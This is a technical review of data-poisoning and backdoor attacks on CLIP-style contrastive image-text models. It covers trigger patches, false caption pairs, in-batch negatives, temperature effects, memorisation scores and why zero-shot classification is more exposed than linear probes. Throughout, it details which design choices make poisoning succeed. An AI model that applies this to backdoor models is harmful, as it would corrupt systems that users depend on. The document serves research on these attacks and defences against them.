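A backdoor works only if the image with the trigger ends up near the target's caption and that caption stays near real images of the target. *CorruptEncoder* (2022) uses half of its poisoned pairs for each condition, so half of them show the real target with a correct caption. Carlini and Terzis use all of theirs for the first condition and rely on honest captions already in the dataset for the second. This should work well for common targets such as bananas, but perhaps less well for targets that few captions mention.

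The case for diverse captions is still based mostly on reasoning rather than experiments. Carlini and Terzis varied the number of poisoned pairs, the patch, the model and the dataset size, but did not compare diverse captions with repeated ones.

### Swapping the encoders

A more direct way to find out which encoder has changed is to replace it with a clean one. Xiang and colleagues did this with their version of Carlini and Terzis's backdoor. They trained OpenAI's released CLIP further on poisoned data, then combined its encoders with those of a clean copy. The test images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so a model that ignored the trigger would give the attacker's label about 10 percent of the time.

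| Image encoder | Text encoder | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 9.9% |
| Poisoned | Clean | 99.99% |
| Clean | Poisoned | 9.9% |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | 100% |

The backdoor is entirely in the poisoned image encoder, and the poisoned text encoder adds nothing measurable to it. A second attack, which also used false pairs but with a specially designed trigger, gave almost the same four numbers.

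This is stronger evidence about models that were already trained before being poisoned than about models that learn from poisoned data from the start. OpenAI's text encoder had already learned what "airplane" means from 400 million pairs, so there was little need for it to change. When training starts from scratch, both encoders have random weights, and the text encoder has not yet learned what words mean. The same test would be hard to run in that case, because two models trained separately from scratch have unrelated embedding spaces, and an image encoder from one would not work with a text encoder from the other.

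Text encoders can still be backdoored despite this result. Xiang and colleagues did it by training only the text encoder, with a loss function written for the purpose. They put the meaningless string "xbtd" in front of a prompt for an automobile, and 99.1 percent of airplane images then matched that prompt best. But their attacker controls the training and can freeze the image encoder, while someone who can only add pairs to a dataset can influence the outcome only through the images and captions they choose.

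Yang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, found that false pairs can affect either encoder. To make searches for sheep return pictures of aeroplanes, they fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP on captions about sheep paired with such pictures. The attack still worked when they froze one encoder and trained only the other. Before the attack, the highest-ranked aeroplane came 48th on average in the search results. It rose to about 3rd when they trained only the image encoder, and to between 3rd and 4th when they trained only the text encoder. However, training only the text encoder put an aeroplane in first place more often.

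### Measuring memorisation

Carlini and Terzis expected the model to absorb false pairs because trained models fit their training data more closely than new data, and this gap is especially large in contrastive models. In *Captured by Captions* (2025), Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues developed a way to measure how closely CLIP fits an individual pair.

They compare two models. One, called f, trains on a dataset that includes the pair, and the other, g, trains on the same dataset without it. For either model, which can be written h, the alignment of image I and caption T is

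$$A(h,I,T)=\mathrm{sim}(h(I),h(T))-\operatorname*{mean}_{t}\,\mathrm{sim}(h(I),h(t))-\operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,\mathrm{sim}(h(i),h(T))$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, $h(I)$ and $h(T)$ are the embeddings from the model's image and text encoders, and t and i are captions and images that neither model trained on. The first term is high when the image and its caption are close. The other two lower the score if the image is close to captions in general, or the caption to images in general. The memorisation score is the difference between the two models:

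$$M(I,T)=A(f,I,T)-A(g,I,T)$$

The subtraction separates memorising a pair from generalising to it. Suppose a photograph of a dog has the caption "a dog in the snow". Even a model that never trained on the pair will embed the two close together, so adding the pair to the training data changes little and the score is low. If the caption is about basketball, only a model that trained on the pair is likely to embed the two close together, so the score can be much higher.

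Training two models for every pair would take too much compute, so Wang and colleagues tested 5,000 pairs at once. They trained one model, f, with those pairs and another, g, with other pairs in their place, both for 100 epochs on the hand-captioned COCO dataset. They then rescaled the scores to between −1 and 1, where 0 means no memorisation.

When the captions of 500 of the 5,000 images were shuffled, the false pairs had an average score of 0.586, compared with 0.440 for the other 4,500. With no captions shuffled, the correct pairs scored 0.438, so absorbing 500 false pairs barely affected how the model learned the rest. This fits the finding that poisoned models do about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. Supervised networks also memorise mislabelled images, so this behaviour is not unique to contrastive training.

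Wang and colleagues suggest that CLIP can memorise a typical image because its caption is wrong or vague, which is the situation an attacker creates. When they trained a model on the images alone, only 47 of the 500 images it memorised most were also among the 500 that CLIP's image encoder memorised most.

### Does the text encoder memorise more?

Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP memorises more in its text encoder than in its image encoder, but their evidence is thin. The conclusion seems to fit poorly with Carlini and Terzis's attack, which needs the image encoder to change.

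The main score covers both encoders together, so the paper uses an older measure to examine each one separately. It measures how much closer the embeddings of two versions of the same input are in a model trained on that input than in one that was not. The average was 0.209 for the text encoder and 0.168 for the image encoder. But the two versions of an image were different crops of it, while the two versions of a text were captions that people had written separately for the same photograph and that may have few words in common. The averages therefore come from different tasks, and the gap between them may have little to do with how much each encoder memorises. The paper also gives 0.209 as the score of CLIP's image encoder in a later comparison, which would remove the gap.

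A second argument comes from varying the training data. Rotating among five captions for each image lowered the main memorisation score from 0.438 to 0.423. Rotating among five generated images for each caption lowered it by almost the same amount, to 0.424.

Even if the text encoder memorises more in ordinary training, an attack on images could still succeed. In the shuffling test, each image had one false caption, so nothing favoured moving the image's embedding over the caption's. An attacker removes that symmetry by pairing one image with many captions, or by putting one trigger on many images.

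An attacker can use varied captions to poison a model. The photograph only has to end up among captions about basketball, and every caption in the attacker's set pulls it that way, whether or not the model remembers any one of them. The result with five captions is not good evidence that variety protects a model, because the score measures how well the model has learned a particular pairing, and with five captions in rotation, each pairing came up in only 20 of the 100 epochs. All five captions also described the photograph correctly, unlike an attacker's.

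### Pairs that the model sees once

Large models usually see each pair far fewer than 100 times, so Wang and colleagues trained two more models on about 7 million pairs from YFCC100M, using each pair only once. The average memorisation score was 0.425, close to the 0.438 for 100 epochs on COCO.

That closeness is hard to interpret, because the researchers rescaled each set of scores by the distance between its own highest and lowest values. A score of 0.4 on one dataset may therefore represent a larger change in similarity than 0.4 on the other. Rescaling does not change the ranking of pairs within a dataset. The most memorised pairs still had captions that barely described the image, such as a photographer's credit or the signature that a phone adds to an email. So a mismatched pair can affect the encoders after a single exposure, though these results do not show whether the effect would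 be large enough to change a label.

A targeted poisoning attack can show the model the same photograph many times in one pass over the data. If an attacker plants 30 copies of a photograph, each with a different caption, the model trains on that photograph 30 times in the pass.

### From one photograph to a trigger

A backdoor has to work on images the model has never seen, so memorising individual photographs would be useless. The attacker therefore varies the poisoned images and keeps only the patch the same.

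Three poisoned images might show a street, a horse and a bowl of soup, each with the patch and a caption about bananas. The image encoder could learn three separate exceptions, but it could not move all images of horses towards banana captions without raising the loss on clean pairs with horses. The patch, however, appears in every poisoned image and in almost no clean ones. If the encoder moves any image with the patch towards banana captions, the loss falls on all the poisoned pairs at once and hardly rises anywhere else. Three exceptions may be just as easy to learn as this one rule, but with 300 poisoned pairs the rule is much simpler than 300 exceptions, which may be why backdoors take more poisoned pairs than targeted attacks.

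The encoder learned to respond to what the poisoned images had in common. When Carlini and Terzis always put the patch in the upper left corner during training, the encoder learned a pattern in that corner, and the backdoor was weaker if they put the patch elsewhere at test time. When they trained with enough patches in random positions, the encoder learned the pattern regardless of position, and the backdoor worked equally well wherever they put it.

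*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) compares two CLIP-based classifiers, one trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and the other on a backdoored version of the dataset. The researchers used a tool that describes in words what each attention head in the image encoder responds to. (Attention heads are the parts of a Transformer that combine information from different places in the input.) Adding the trigger patch to an image left these concepts largely the same in the clean classifier but changed them substantially in the backdoored one. Because both classifiers learned from labels, the experiment shows how a backdoor can affect CLIP's image encoder, but not how contrastive training creates the backdoor.

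### Where the poisoned images end up

If the patch really becomes the main cue, images with the patch should have similar embeddings whatever else they show. The similarity of 0.78 that Carlini and Terzis measured between patched images fits this. To see how strong an effect it is, write the embedding of the i-th patched image as

$$u_i = b\,p + \sqrt{1-b^2}\;r_i$$

where $p$ is a vector of length 1 for the direction that all patched images share, $r_i$ is a vector of length 1 for everything else in image i, and $b$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the $r_i$ are at right angles to $p$ and to one another, the similarity of two patched images is $b^2$. A similarity of 0.78 then makes $b$ about 0.88. In other words, a patch that covers half a percent of the image largely determines where the embedding points. (Correcting for the similarity of 0.1 between ordinary images lowers $b$ only to 0.87.)

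Carlini and Terzis also found that the probability of two ordinary images receiving the same label rises roughly exponentially with their similarity. Images that lie close together should therefore tend to share a label. The poisoned captions influence which label they share, since the patch only determines which images the encoder groups together.

Huang and colleagues measured how far the same images are from clean ones. They drew a random batch of 2,048 pairs and measured the distance from each image's embedding to its 16th-nearest neighbour among the other embeddings in the batch. A long distance means the neighbourhood is sparse. With a ResNet-50 and the patch, a random poisoned image had a longer distance than a random clean one 99.75 percent of the time. For targeted poisoning, the figure was 99.96 percent.

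Poisoned images are similar to one another but have sparse neighbourhoods because there are so few of them. At a poison rate of 0.01 percent, a batch of 2,048 contains a poisoned pair only about once in every five batches. When one appears, the other poisoned images are almost certainly absent, so its 16th-nearest neighbour is a clean image or caption some way off. Huang and colleagues checked this by raising the share of poisoned pairs in a batch. The distances for poisoned images fell sharply, while those for clean images stayed about the same.

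In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, the poisoned images form a tight group away from the clean data. This suggests that they do not mix with real photographs of bananas, even though the model labels them "banana". The plot is not conclusive, because flattening the embeddings distorts the distances between them. But the attack can work without such mixing, as long as the banana prompt is the closest one to the patched images.

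Poisoned images can form an isolated group without producing a working backdoor. With the Vision Transformer, the warping trigger WaNet worked on only 12.2 percent of new images, yet the poisoned training images had longer distances than clean ones 98.45 percent of the time. The encoder may have memorised the poisoned images one by one without learning to recognise the warp, or it may have learned to recognise the warp but placed warped images too far from the banana prompt. Measuring how similar new warped images are to one another, as Carlini and Terzis did for images with their patch, would help distinguish these explanations.

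## What the other captions in the batch do to a poisoned pair

So far, the calculations have mostly treated a false pair as if it were alone. In training, it shares a batch with hundreds or thousands of other pairs, and the loss counts all their captions as wrong matches for the poisoned image, even any that describe it well. If the image shows a cat, training pushes it away from a caption about a cat. This may explain the attack's strength, since the poisoned pair pulls the image towards the false label while the other captions in the batch push it away from the true one. The size of that push depends on the temperature, the batch size and whether the batch contains a suitable caption at all.

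### Where the push comes from

Consider the half of the loss that compares one image with all N captions in the batch. Let $u$ be the image's embedding, and number the captions so that the image's own is $v_1$. The softmax gives caption k the share

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(\langle u,v_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}\exp(\langle u,v_m\rangle/\tau)}$$

and the image's loss is $-\log p_1$, which expands to

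$$\ell=-\frac{\langle u,v_1\rangle}{\tau}+\log\sum_{m=1}^{N}\exp(\langle u,v_m\rangle/\tau)$$

The first term produces the pull described in the previous section. The gradient of the second term is the average of all the caption embeddings, weighted by their shares and divided by $\tau$. Training moves against the gradient, so the image moves in the direction

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u}=\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(v_1-\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_k v_k\Big)=\frac{1}{\tau}\Big((1-p_1)\,v_1-\sum_{k=2}^{N}p_k v_k\Big)$$

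The right-hand version separates the pull towards the image's own caption from the pushes away from the others. Because the shares add up to 1, the pull has the same weight as all the pushes together. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, derived this balance for training on images alone, where a matched pair is two altered versions of one image. (The encoder rescales its output to length 1, so only the part of the step at right angles to $u$ has any effect.)

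Training pushes an image hardest away from the wrong caption most similar to it. If one wrong caption's similarity to the image is 0.25 higher than another's, its push is $\exp(0.25/\tau)$ times as strong, which is about 36 times at a temperature of 0.07 and 72 billion times at 0.01. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) uses this effect by setting lower temperatures for wrong matches that probably come from the same kind of data. According to the paper, a multiplier outside the exponential would have a negligible effect by comparison.

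### One cat photograph and four captions

Suppose an attacker captions a photograph of a cat "a photo of a banana", and the batch has three other captions. At a temperature of 0.07, the numbers might be as follows.

| Caption | Similarity to the photograph | Softmax share | Weight in the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a banana" (its own) | 0.05 | 0.026 | +0.974 |
| "our cat asleep on the sofa" | 0.30 | 0.922 | −0.922 |
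| "vintage road bike, one owner" | 0.05 | 0.026 | −0.026 |
| "Tuesday lunch special" | 0.05 | 0.026 | −0.026 |

The loss is 3.65, and the step pushes the photograph away from the cat caption almost as hard as it pulls it towards the banana caption. If an unrelated caption replaced the cat caption, all four shares would be 0.25 and the pull would have a weight of 0.75. The cat caption therefore makes the pull about 30 percent stronger and gives the push a useful direction.

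Later in training, the photograph might have a similarity of 0.35 to the banana caption and 0.05 to the other three. The loss and the weight of the pull are then both only 0.04, so the false pair now has little effect on the photograph.

### The same photograph in a larger batch

The cat caption matters more in a batch of four captions than it usually does, because a batch of 1,024 has 1,022 other wrong captions. The table gives the cat caption's softmax share when its similarity is 0.30 and every other caption's is 0.05.

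| Temperature | Batch of 4 | Batch of 1,024 | Batch of 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 92% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.03 | 99.9% | 80% | 11% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At CLIP's starting temperature, nearly all the push in a large batch comes from unrelated captions. At 0.01, the lowest temperature CLIP allowed, the push comes almost entirely from the cat caption. CLIP learns the temperature during training, so the same false pair could get very different pushes at different times. Real similarities also vary more than in this example, and at a low temperature the closest wrong caption gets most of the weight, even if it is about a fox.

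The cat caption hardly changes the pull towards the banana caption. In a batch of 1,024 at a temperature of 0.07, that pull has a weight of about 0.999 with or without the cat caption, because the many other captions already keep the banana caption's share of the probability tiny.

Unrelated captions may also help the attacker in a simpler way, by keeping the pull strong for longer. With the same similarities of 0.35 and 0.05, the loss rises from 0.04 in a batch of four to 2.7 in a batch of 1,024, where the pull still has 93 percent of its full weight. For the image's own caption to get half the total, its similarity must exceed that of the others by $\tau\log(N-1)$. At a temperature of 0.07, that is 0.08 for four captions and 0.49 for 1,024. But correctly captioned pairs benefit too, so this doesn't give false pairs a special advantage.

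### How often the right wrong caption turns up

In the smallest successful attack by Carlini and Terzis, the three false pairs appeared 90 times in total over 30 epochs. Each was nearly always the only poisoned pair in its batch of 1,024. The chance that any two shared a batch at any point in training was about 3 percent.

True captions for the photograph's subject may be rare too. Suppose one caption in 10,000 names it. The chance that at least one of the other 1,023 captions in a batch does so is

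$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1023}\approx 0.097$$

or roughly one batch in ten. Of the 90 exposures, only about nine would then include a push away from a caption that names the true subject. For a subject that one caption in 1,000 names, the chance rises to 64 percent.

A larger batch is much more likely to include another caption that names the subject of the poisoned image. If one caption in 10,000 names it, at least one would appear in about 96 percent of CLIP's batches of 32,768, but in only 1.3 percent of the batches of 128 that Bansal and colleagues used. Their backdoor still worked with 75 poisoned pairs, each seen once in each of 64 epochs. If all the subjects were this rare, only about 60 of those 4,800 exposures would have included another caption naming the subject. This count leaves out captions that can be close to an image without naming what it shows, such as "napping after breakfast"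 for the cat. Still, frequently pushing poisoned images away from obvious true captions does not seem necessary for a backdoor.

Another result suggests that the mix of pairs in a batch is not decisive. Yao and colleagues kept the poison rate fixed and increased the size of the dataset, which raised the total number of poisoned pairs but not the average number per batch. Attack success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned pairs, then levelled off. Larger datasets also mean more training steps, so this test does not isolate the effect of the poison count, but the result fits the earlier evidence that the count matters more than the rate.

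Kuniyilh and Machacy list the choice of negatives among the parts of contrastive training that an attacker could exploit. An attacker who can only put pairs on the web has little opportunity to influence this choice, because the developer's software assigns pairs to batches.

### Captions that really are about bananas

If the batch contains a correctly paired banana caption, training also treats that caption as a wrong match for the poisoned cat photograph and pushes the photograph away from the attacker's target. This matters most once the attack has started to work, because the photograph is then close to banana captions in general.

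The earlier model of captions, with $c$ as the direction for the concept and $a$ as how much of a caption is about it, shows how much this can hinder the attack. If all the banana captions in the batch have the same $a$, and the other captions have no part in that direction, the step moves the photograph along $c$ by

$$\frac{a}{\tau}\,(1-P)$$

where $P$ is the combined softmax share of all the banana captions, including the false one. This is never negative. Correct banana captions can weaken the pull towards "banana", but in this half of the loss they can't reverse it.

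For example, in the later stage of the four-caption case, the false caption is at 0.35. If a correct banana caption at 0.30 replaces one of the unrelated captions, the false caption pulls with a weight of 0.34 and the correct one pushes with a weight of 0.32. The part they share nearly cancels, leaving a net pull of 0.02$a$ instead of 0.04$a$ (before dividing by the temperature). The overall pull is then mostly towards the details peculiar to the false caption.

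The result changes if the false caption is less clearly about bananas than the correct one. If its $a$ were half as large, the photograph would move away from "banana" in this example. Attackers therefore have another reason to use captions that plainly name the target.

The attacker's own pairs can also interfere with each other. With 300 poisoned pairs in 3 million, each one shares its batch of 1,024 with another about 10 percent of the time. Training then treats each pair's false caption as a wrong match for the other's image.

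Correct target captions also help the attacker, because they keep the target's name close to real pictures of it. An experiment in *CorruptEncoder* suggests that this benefit can be larger than the effect of pushing poisoned images away. *CorruptEncoder* put 500 poisoned pairs into 500,000 and first used Carlini and Terzis's backdoor, which succeeded 94 percent of the time for "street sign" and 96 percent for "ski mask", but almost never for "Rottweiler", "komondor" (a breed of dog) or "lorikeet" (a kind of parrot). The paper's own attack, which uses half of the poison for correctly captioned pictures of the target, raised the last three to 57, 61 and 89 percent. If correct captions had mainly pushed poisoned images away, adding them should have made the attack worse. But the two attacks may differ in other ways, and the three difficult targets may have started with too few correct captions.

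### The view from the caption

The other half of the loss compares one caption with every image in the batch. If $q_k$ is the share of the caption's total score that goes to image k, the caption moves in the direction

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(u_1-\sum_{k=1}^{N}q_k u_k\Big)$$

The training step moves the false banana caption towards the cat photograph and away from the other images in the batch. If one of those images shows a real banana and has a similarity of 0.30 to the caption, while the others have 0.05, the numbers are the same as in the first example, and the step pushes the caption away from the real banana with a weight of 0.92.

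This works against the attacker. But a real banana picture appears in the batch about as rarely as a banana caption does, and training on that picture with its own caption pulls banana captions back towards it.

This half of the loss also acts on the poisoned photograph through other people's captions. Suppose a correct cat caption has a similarity of 0.30 to both its own picture and the poisoned one. In a batch of four at a temperature of 0.07, each of these two pictures gets a share of about 0.49. The loss pushes the poisoned one away from the cat caption with that weight, which helps the attack in the same way as before.

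Correct banana captions can weaken the attack more here. Each caption has its own softmax, so the pushes on an image can add up to more or less than the pull on it. Once the poisoned photograph is near the banana captions, several of them together could push it away harder than its own caption pulls it in. The attack can still succeed, since the photograph only has to be closer to the banana prompt than to the other prompts.

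### A hard push does not always mean a fast move

These formulas describe forces on embeddings, but training changes the encoder's weights, which all images share. A step that moves one cat photograph away from cat captions tends to move similar cats too, and their own captions pull them back. A photograph very close to cat captions therefore gets a strong push away from them, but the pull on similar cats may strongly oppose it.

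Yang and colleagues think the resistance matters more. They argue that the closer a cat image is to other cat images at the start, the harder it is to poison. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* gives a similar reason. It argues that similar pairs have gradients that point in much the same direction, so together they change the model quickly, while poisoned pairs' gradients do not align with those of clean pairs. It reports that early in training, similarity grows more slowly within poisoned pairs than within clean ones.

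The delay may be short. After one epoch with a poison rate of 0.01 percent, Yang and colleagues could no longer use similarity to separate poisoned pairs from clean ones. On YFCC, all three kinds of attack that Yao and colleagues tried reached high success rates after a few epochs. Neither result shows whether the negatives caused this rapid progress.

### What happens when the batch size or temperature changes

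The idea that negatives strengthen the attack rests on the formulas and indirect evidence. A good test would train CLIP several times on the same poisoned data and change only the negatives, but none of the work discussed here does this. The attacks described earlier worked with batches of 128 to 3,072 pairs, though too many other settings differed to show whether batch size had an effect.

Researchers have varied these settings more carefully in contrastive training on images alone. In *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked SimCLR, a method whose InfoNCE loss matches two altered versions of each image. They put an optimized trigger on 1 percent of the training images in CIFAR-10, all from the target class. Batch size made little difference, at least over the range they tested. The attack's success rate was 90.9 percent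 with batches of 256, 91.3 percent with 512 and 89.4 percent with 1,024.

Temperature seemed to matter a great deal:

| Temperature | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.2% |
| 0.2 | 12.2% |
| 0.5 | 26.8% |
| 0.8 | 81.9% |

With ten classes, chance alone would give a rate of 10 percent. If concentrating the push on close negatives helped the attacker, the trend should run the other way. Sun and colleagues argue that contrastive training spreads different images apart, which weakens the link between the target class and images with the trigger. Wang and Liu found that lower temperatures do spread embeddings more evenly and push images of the same class further apart.

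But the temperature figures are doubtful. The paper presents the same attack as a success in its opening experiment, which used SimCLR at a temperature of 0.2, while its later test gives 12.2 percent at that temperature.

Even if the figures are right, they may not apply to CLIP. A batch of 512 in this experiment has about five images with the trigger and 50 from the target class, and the loss treats them all as wrong matches for one another. In a web dataset, a poisoned pair may be the only pair in its batch related to the target. The experiment also has no false caption to pull the image towards the target.

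### Contrastive methods without negatives

Some image-only training methods use no negatives, which allows a more direct comparison. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) attacked two methods with negatives (MoCo v2 and SimCLR) and two without (BYOL and SimSiam), using 100 ImageNet classes and about 650 poisoned images.

| How the attacker links trigger and target | MoCo v2 | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
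|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the trigger on pictures of the target | 50.9% | 33.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% |
| Joins a triggered picture and a target picture into one image | 84.8% | 64.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% |
| Makes the two pictures a matched pair during training | 97.3% | 97.7% | 98.5% | 96.1% |

The last row is the most relevant to CLIP. There, training treats an unrelated picture with the trigger as the match for a picture of the target, much as CLIP treats a false caption as the match for its image. The attack then succeeds almost every time, with or without negatives. An attacker has to interfere with the training process to create such a match between images, but anyone who can write a caption can create one in image-text data.

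This is fairly strong evidence that a backdoor does not need in-batch negatives if the attacker can choose the matched pairs. The four methods differ in other ways, though, and BYOL and SimSiam have their own ways of keeping embeddings apart. Direct pairing worked less well on CIFAR-10, with success rates from 69.3 to 79.5 percent, but the methods without negatives fell within that range.

Negatives also do not fully explain why some image-only backdoors weaken during long training. Chen, Gui and colleagues repeated the image-only version of CorruptEncoder and found that its success rate reached 60 to 80 percent within the first 50 to 100 epochs, then often fell. This happened with MoCo v2 and also with BYOL, which has no negatives. The researchers suggest that the pressure to spread embeddings out gradually weakens the link to the target.

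### Scoring each pair separately

SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, keeps the negatives but removes the competition between them. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no question for every image and caption in the batch: do they belong together? The loss for image i and caption j is

$$\log\big(1+\exp(-z_{ij}(t\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle+b))\big)$$

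where $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a matched pair and −1 for any other. The number $t$ plays the role of $1/\tau$, and $b$ is a learned bias that makes "no" the default answer. They start at 10 and −10. (The paper's printed formula and its code give $b$ opposite signs, and this version follows the code.)

With this loss, the pull on a false pair depends only on that pair's own similarity, not on the rest of the batch. In the cat example, with the starting values of $t$ and $b$, the banana caption pulls the photograph with a weight of almost 1. The cat caption pushes it away with a weight of only 0.0009, and each unrelated caption with less than 0.0001. Of the captions not paired with the photograph, the closest still pushes hardest, but the pushes no longer have to add up to the pull. These weights change as the model learns $t$ and $b$.

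If the attack relied on softmax competition, SigLIP should be harder to poison, but the little evidence available does not show that. Chen, Gui and colleagues trained released models further on poisoned image-text pairs, and the backdoor succeeded on 100 percent of images with CLIP and 99 percent with SigLIP. The paper does not specify whether they kept SigLIP's sigmoid loss for this stage. Both models had also finished their original training on other data, so the result is only weak evidence about poisoning SigLIP from the start.

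Close negatives matter for ordinary learning. Zhai and colleagues started with about 16,000 wrong matches per correct pair and removed most of them, leaving as few as 1.6. Keeping only the hardest wrong matches, those with the highest loss, almost preserved accuracy on ImageNet. Removing matches at random reduced accuracy, and keeping only the easiest did not work at all. But they had frozen the image encoder, which a targeted attack has to change.

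Adding more negatives also stops helping at some point. The researchers expected very large batches to improve multilingual training by supplying more hard negatives in the same language, but found no clear gain from batches larger than 32,000 pairs.

"Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training" also compares the sigmoid and softmax losses on corrupted data. In one test, shuffling some of the captions within each batch created false pairs much like an attacker's. As the share of shuffled captions grew, models trained with the sigmoid loss stayed more accurate than those trained with the softmax. This does not necessarily mean they would resist poisoning, because shuffled captions pull images in many unrelated directions, whereas an attacker's captions all pull towards the same target. Ordinary accuracy also does not reveal a targeted attack.

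## Why zero-shot classification exposes the poison

Training on a false image-caption pair moves the image's embedding, but whether the attacker gets the wrong label they want depends on how the user classifies that embedding. A zero-shot classifier compares it with sentences, as training did. A linear probe uses labelled images instead of sentences, so comparing how often the attack succeeds against each classifier shows how much the attack depends on the sentences.

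### Sentences as classifier weights

To sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a user embeds a prompt such as "a photo of a banana" for each class. With several templates, the user averages the embeddings for each class and rescales the average to length 1. If $g$ is the text encoder and $t_{m,k}$ is template m filled in with the name of class k, the result for M templates is

$$w_k=\frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} g(t_{m,k})}{\big\|\sum_{m=1}^{M} g(t_{m,k})\big\|}$$

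The user computes these 1,000 vectors once and stores them. For a photograph with embedding $u$, the model then picks the class with the highest cosine similarity:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_k\,\langle u, w_k\rangle$$

Radford and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary linear classifier with the vectors $w_k$ as its weights. The text encoder generates these weights from the class names, whereas training normally fits them to labelled examples.

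The zero-shot classifier is more accurate when its prompts resemble training captions. Web captions are rarely a single word. Putting the class name into "A photo of a {label}." rather than using it alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5 points.

Averaging also brings the weights closer to where the attacker aims. In the earlier model of captions with $a$ = 0.7, ten poisoned captions pull an image in a direction with similarity 0.95 to the concept, and by the same formula the average of 80 prompts has similarity 0.99 to it. (Phrases such as "a photo of a" don't average out, but every class has them, so they raise all the scores by about the same amount.)

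### The same task in training and in use

Radford and colleagues describe each step of CLIP's training as a classification problem with 32,768 classes, one example of each, and captions as the class descriptions. A false pair is therefore a mislabelled example. Training on a dog photograph with a basketball caption teaches the model to prefer that caption for the photograph. In zero-shot classification, the user asks the model to make the same kind of choice, picking which of 1,000 prompts best fits the photograph.

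Nobody supplies trusted labels between those two steps. The user provides only class names, which can't be used to identify the photographs the encoder has misplaced.

The photograph doesn't have to move very far either. Suppose its similarity is 0.30 to the dog prompt and 0.10 to the basketball prompt before poisoning, and 0.21 and 0.22 afterwards. The classifier now labels it "basketball", because it picks the label with the highest similarity even when the photograph isn't especially close to any prompt. A small lead can also produce a high probability. At a temperature of 0.01, a lead of 0.01 gives "basketball" 73 percent of the probability shared by the two labels, and a lead of 0.05 gives it over 99 percent.

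A zero-shot CLIP classifier's logits, the raw scores that a softmax turns into probabilities, are its embedding similarities divided by the temperature. It differs from other linear classifiers in that its weights are text embeddings of the class prompts. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) suggests that small triggers have such large effects on CLIP because it predicts from embedding similarity instead of a classifier's logits. That can't be the whole explanation, because the similarities and the logits differ only in scale.

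### What a linear probe changes

A linear probe also computes a score for each class, $\langle a_k, u\rangle + b_k$, but the user fits the weights $a_k$ and biases $b_k$ to labelled pictures. The image encoder stays frozen, so the embedding of a misplaced photograph stays where the attacker put it. If it lies among the embeddings of real basketball photographs, a probe fitted to correct labels will still classify it as "basketball", because that is the correct label for the photographs around it.

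Carlini and Terzis tested both a zero-shot classifier and a probe on their poisoned models. With targeted poisoning, the probe was vulnerable if and only if the zero-shot classifier was, but with backdoors, the zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable even when the probe was not. They left explaining this difference to future work.

Estimates of that difference vary across later experiments. The table gives backdoor attack success rates when the user classifies with prompts and when they train a classifier on frozen image embeddings.

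| Experiment | Trigger | Prompts | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, trained from scratch | Patch | 99.94% | 89.81% |
| *BadCLIP++*, OpenAI's CLIP trained further | Patch | 97.00% | 0.19% |
| Same | Faint overlay | 99.62% | 0.01% |
| Same | Slight warp | 98.37% | 0.00% |
| Same | Optimized patch (BadCLIP) | 98.81% | 76.00% |
| Xiang and colleagues, OpenAI's CLIP trained further | Carlini and Terzis's attack | 100% | 100% |

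The results in the first two rows differ sharply, even though both experiments used a ResNet-50, a 16-by-16-pixel patch, 1,500 poisoned pairs, the label "banana" and a probe for ImageNet. The main difference in setup is that poisoning began at the start of training in the first row and after CLIP's original training in the second.

BadCLIP, the earlier attack in the fifth row, optimizes the patch so that triggered images resemble the target's text, and it remained mostly effective under the probe. So further training does not always produce a backdoor that appears only with prompts. The last row also supports this, although it comes from CIFAR-10, where the attacker's label competes with only nine others instead of 999.

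An encoder may also mishandle triggered images even when the attack success rate with a probe is low. *BadCLIP++* trained another probe on the same patch-backdoored encoder to read digits in photographs of house numbers. "Banana" was not an available answer, but the probe misread 87 percent of triggered images, compared with 41 percent of clean ones, and gave 62 percent of the triggered images the same digit. The patch itself may cause some of these errors, and there is no matching test with an unpoisoned encoder to rule this out.

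### Why prompts and probes might disagree

One possible explanation is that a probe can't give weight to something absent from its training pictures. Each labelled picture with embedding $u$ changes the weights for class k by

$$\eta\,(y_k-s_k)\,u$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $s_k$ is the probability the probe currently gives class k. If the weights start at zero, they are always a sum of multiples of the labelled pictures' embeddings. So if the poisoned pairs move triggered images in a direction that no clean picture has, the probe ignores that direction. Prompts don't have this limitation. Their weights come from text, and the poisoned captions pulled triggered images towards text.

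Some evidence suggests that triggered images can match sentences about bananas without lying close to pictures of bananas. In Bansal and colleagues' poisoned model, real banana pictures lay among the other clean pictures, and their average cosine similarity to triggered images was only about 0.25 (converted from the distance in the paper).

But their probe still failed on almost 90 percent of images, so the missing direction can't be the full explanation. In the same paper, the similarity between a picture's embeddings before and after adding a faint noise trigger was only about 0.19 in the poisoned model, compared with 0.80 in a clean one. So little of the original picture remains in the embedding that even a weak resemblance to real bananas might be enough for the probe to choose that label.

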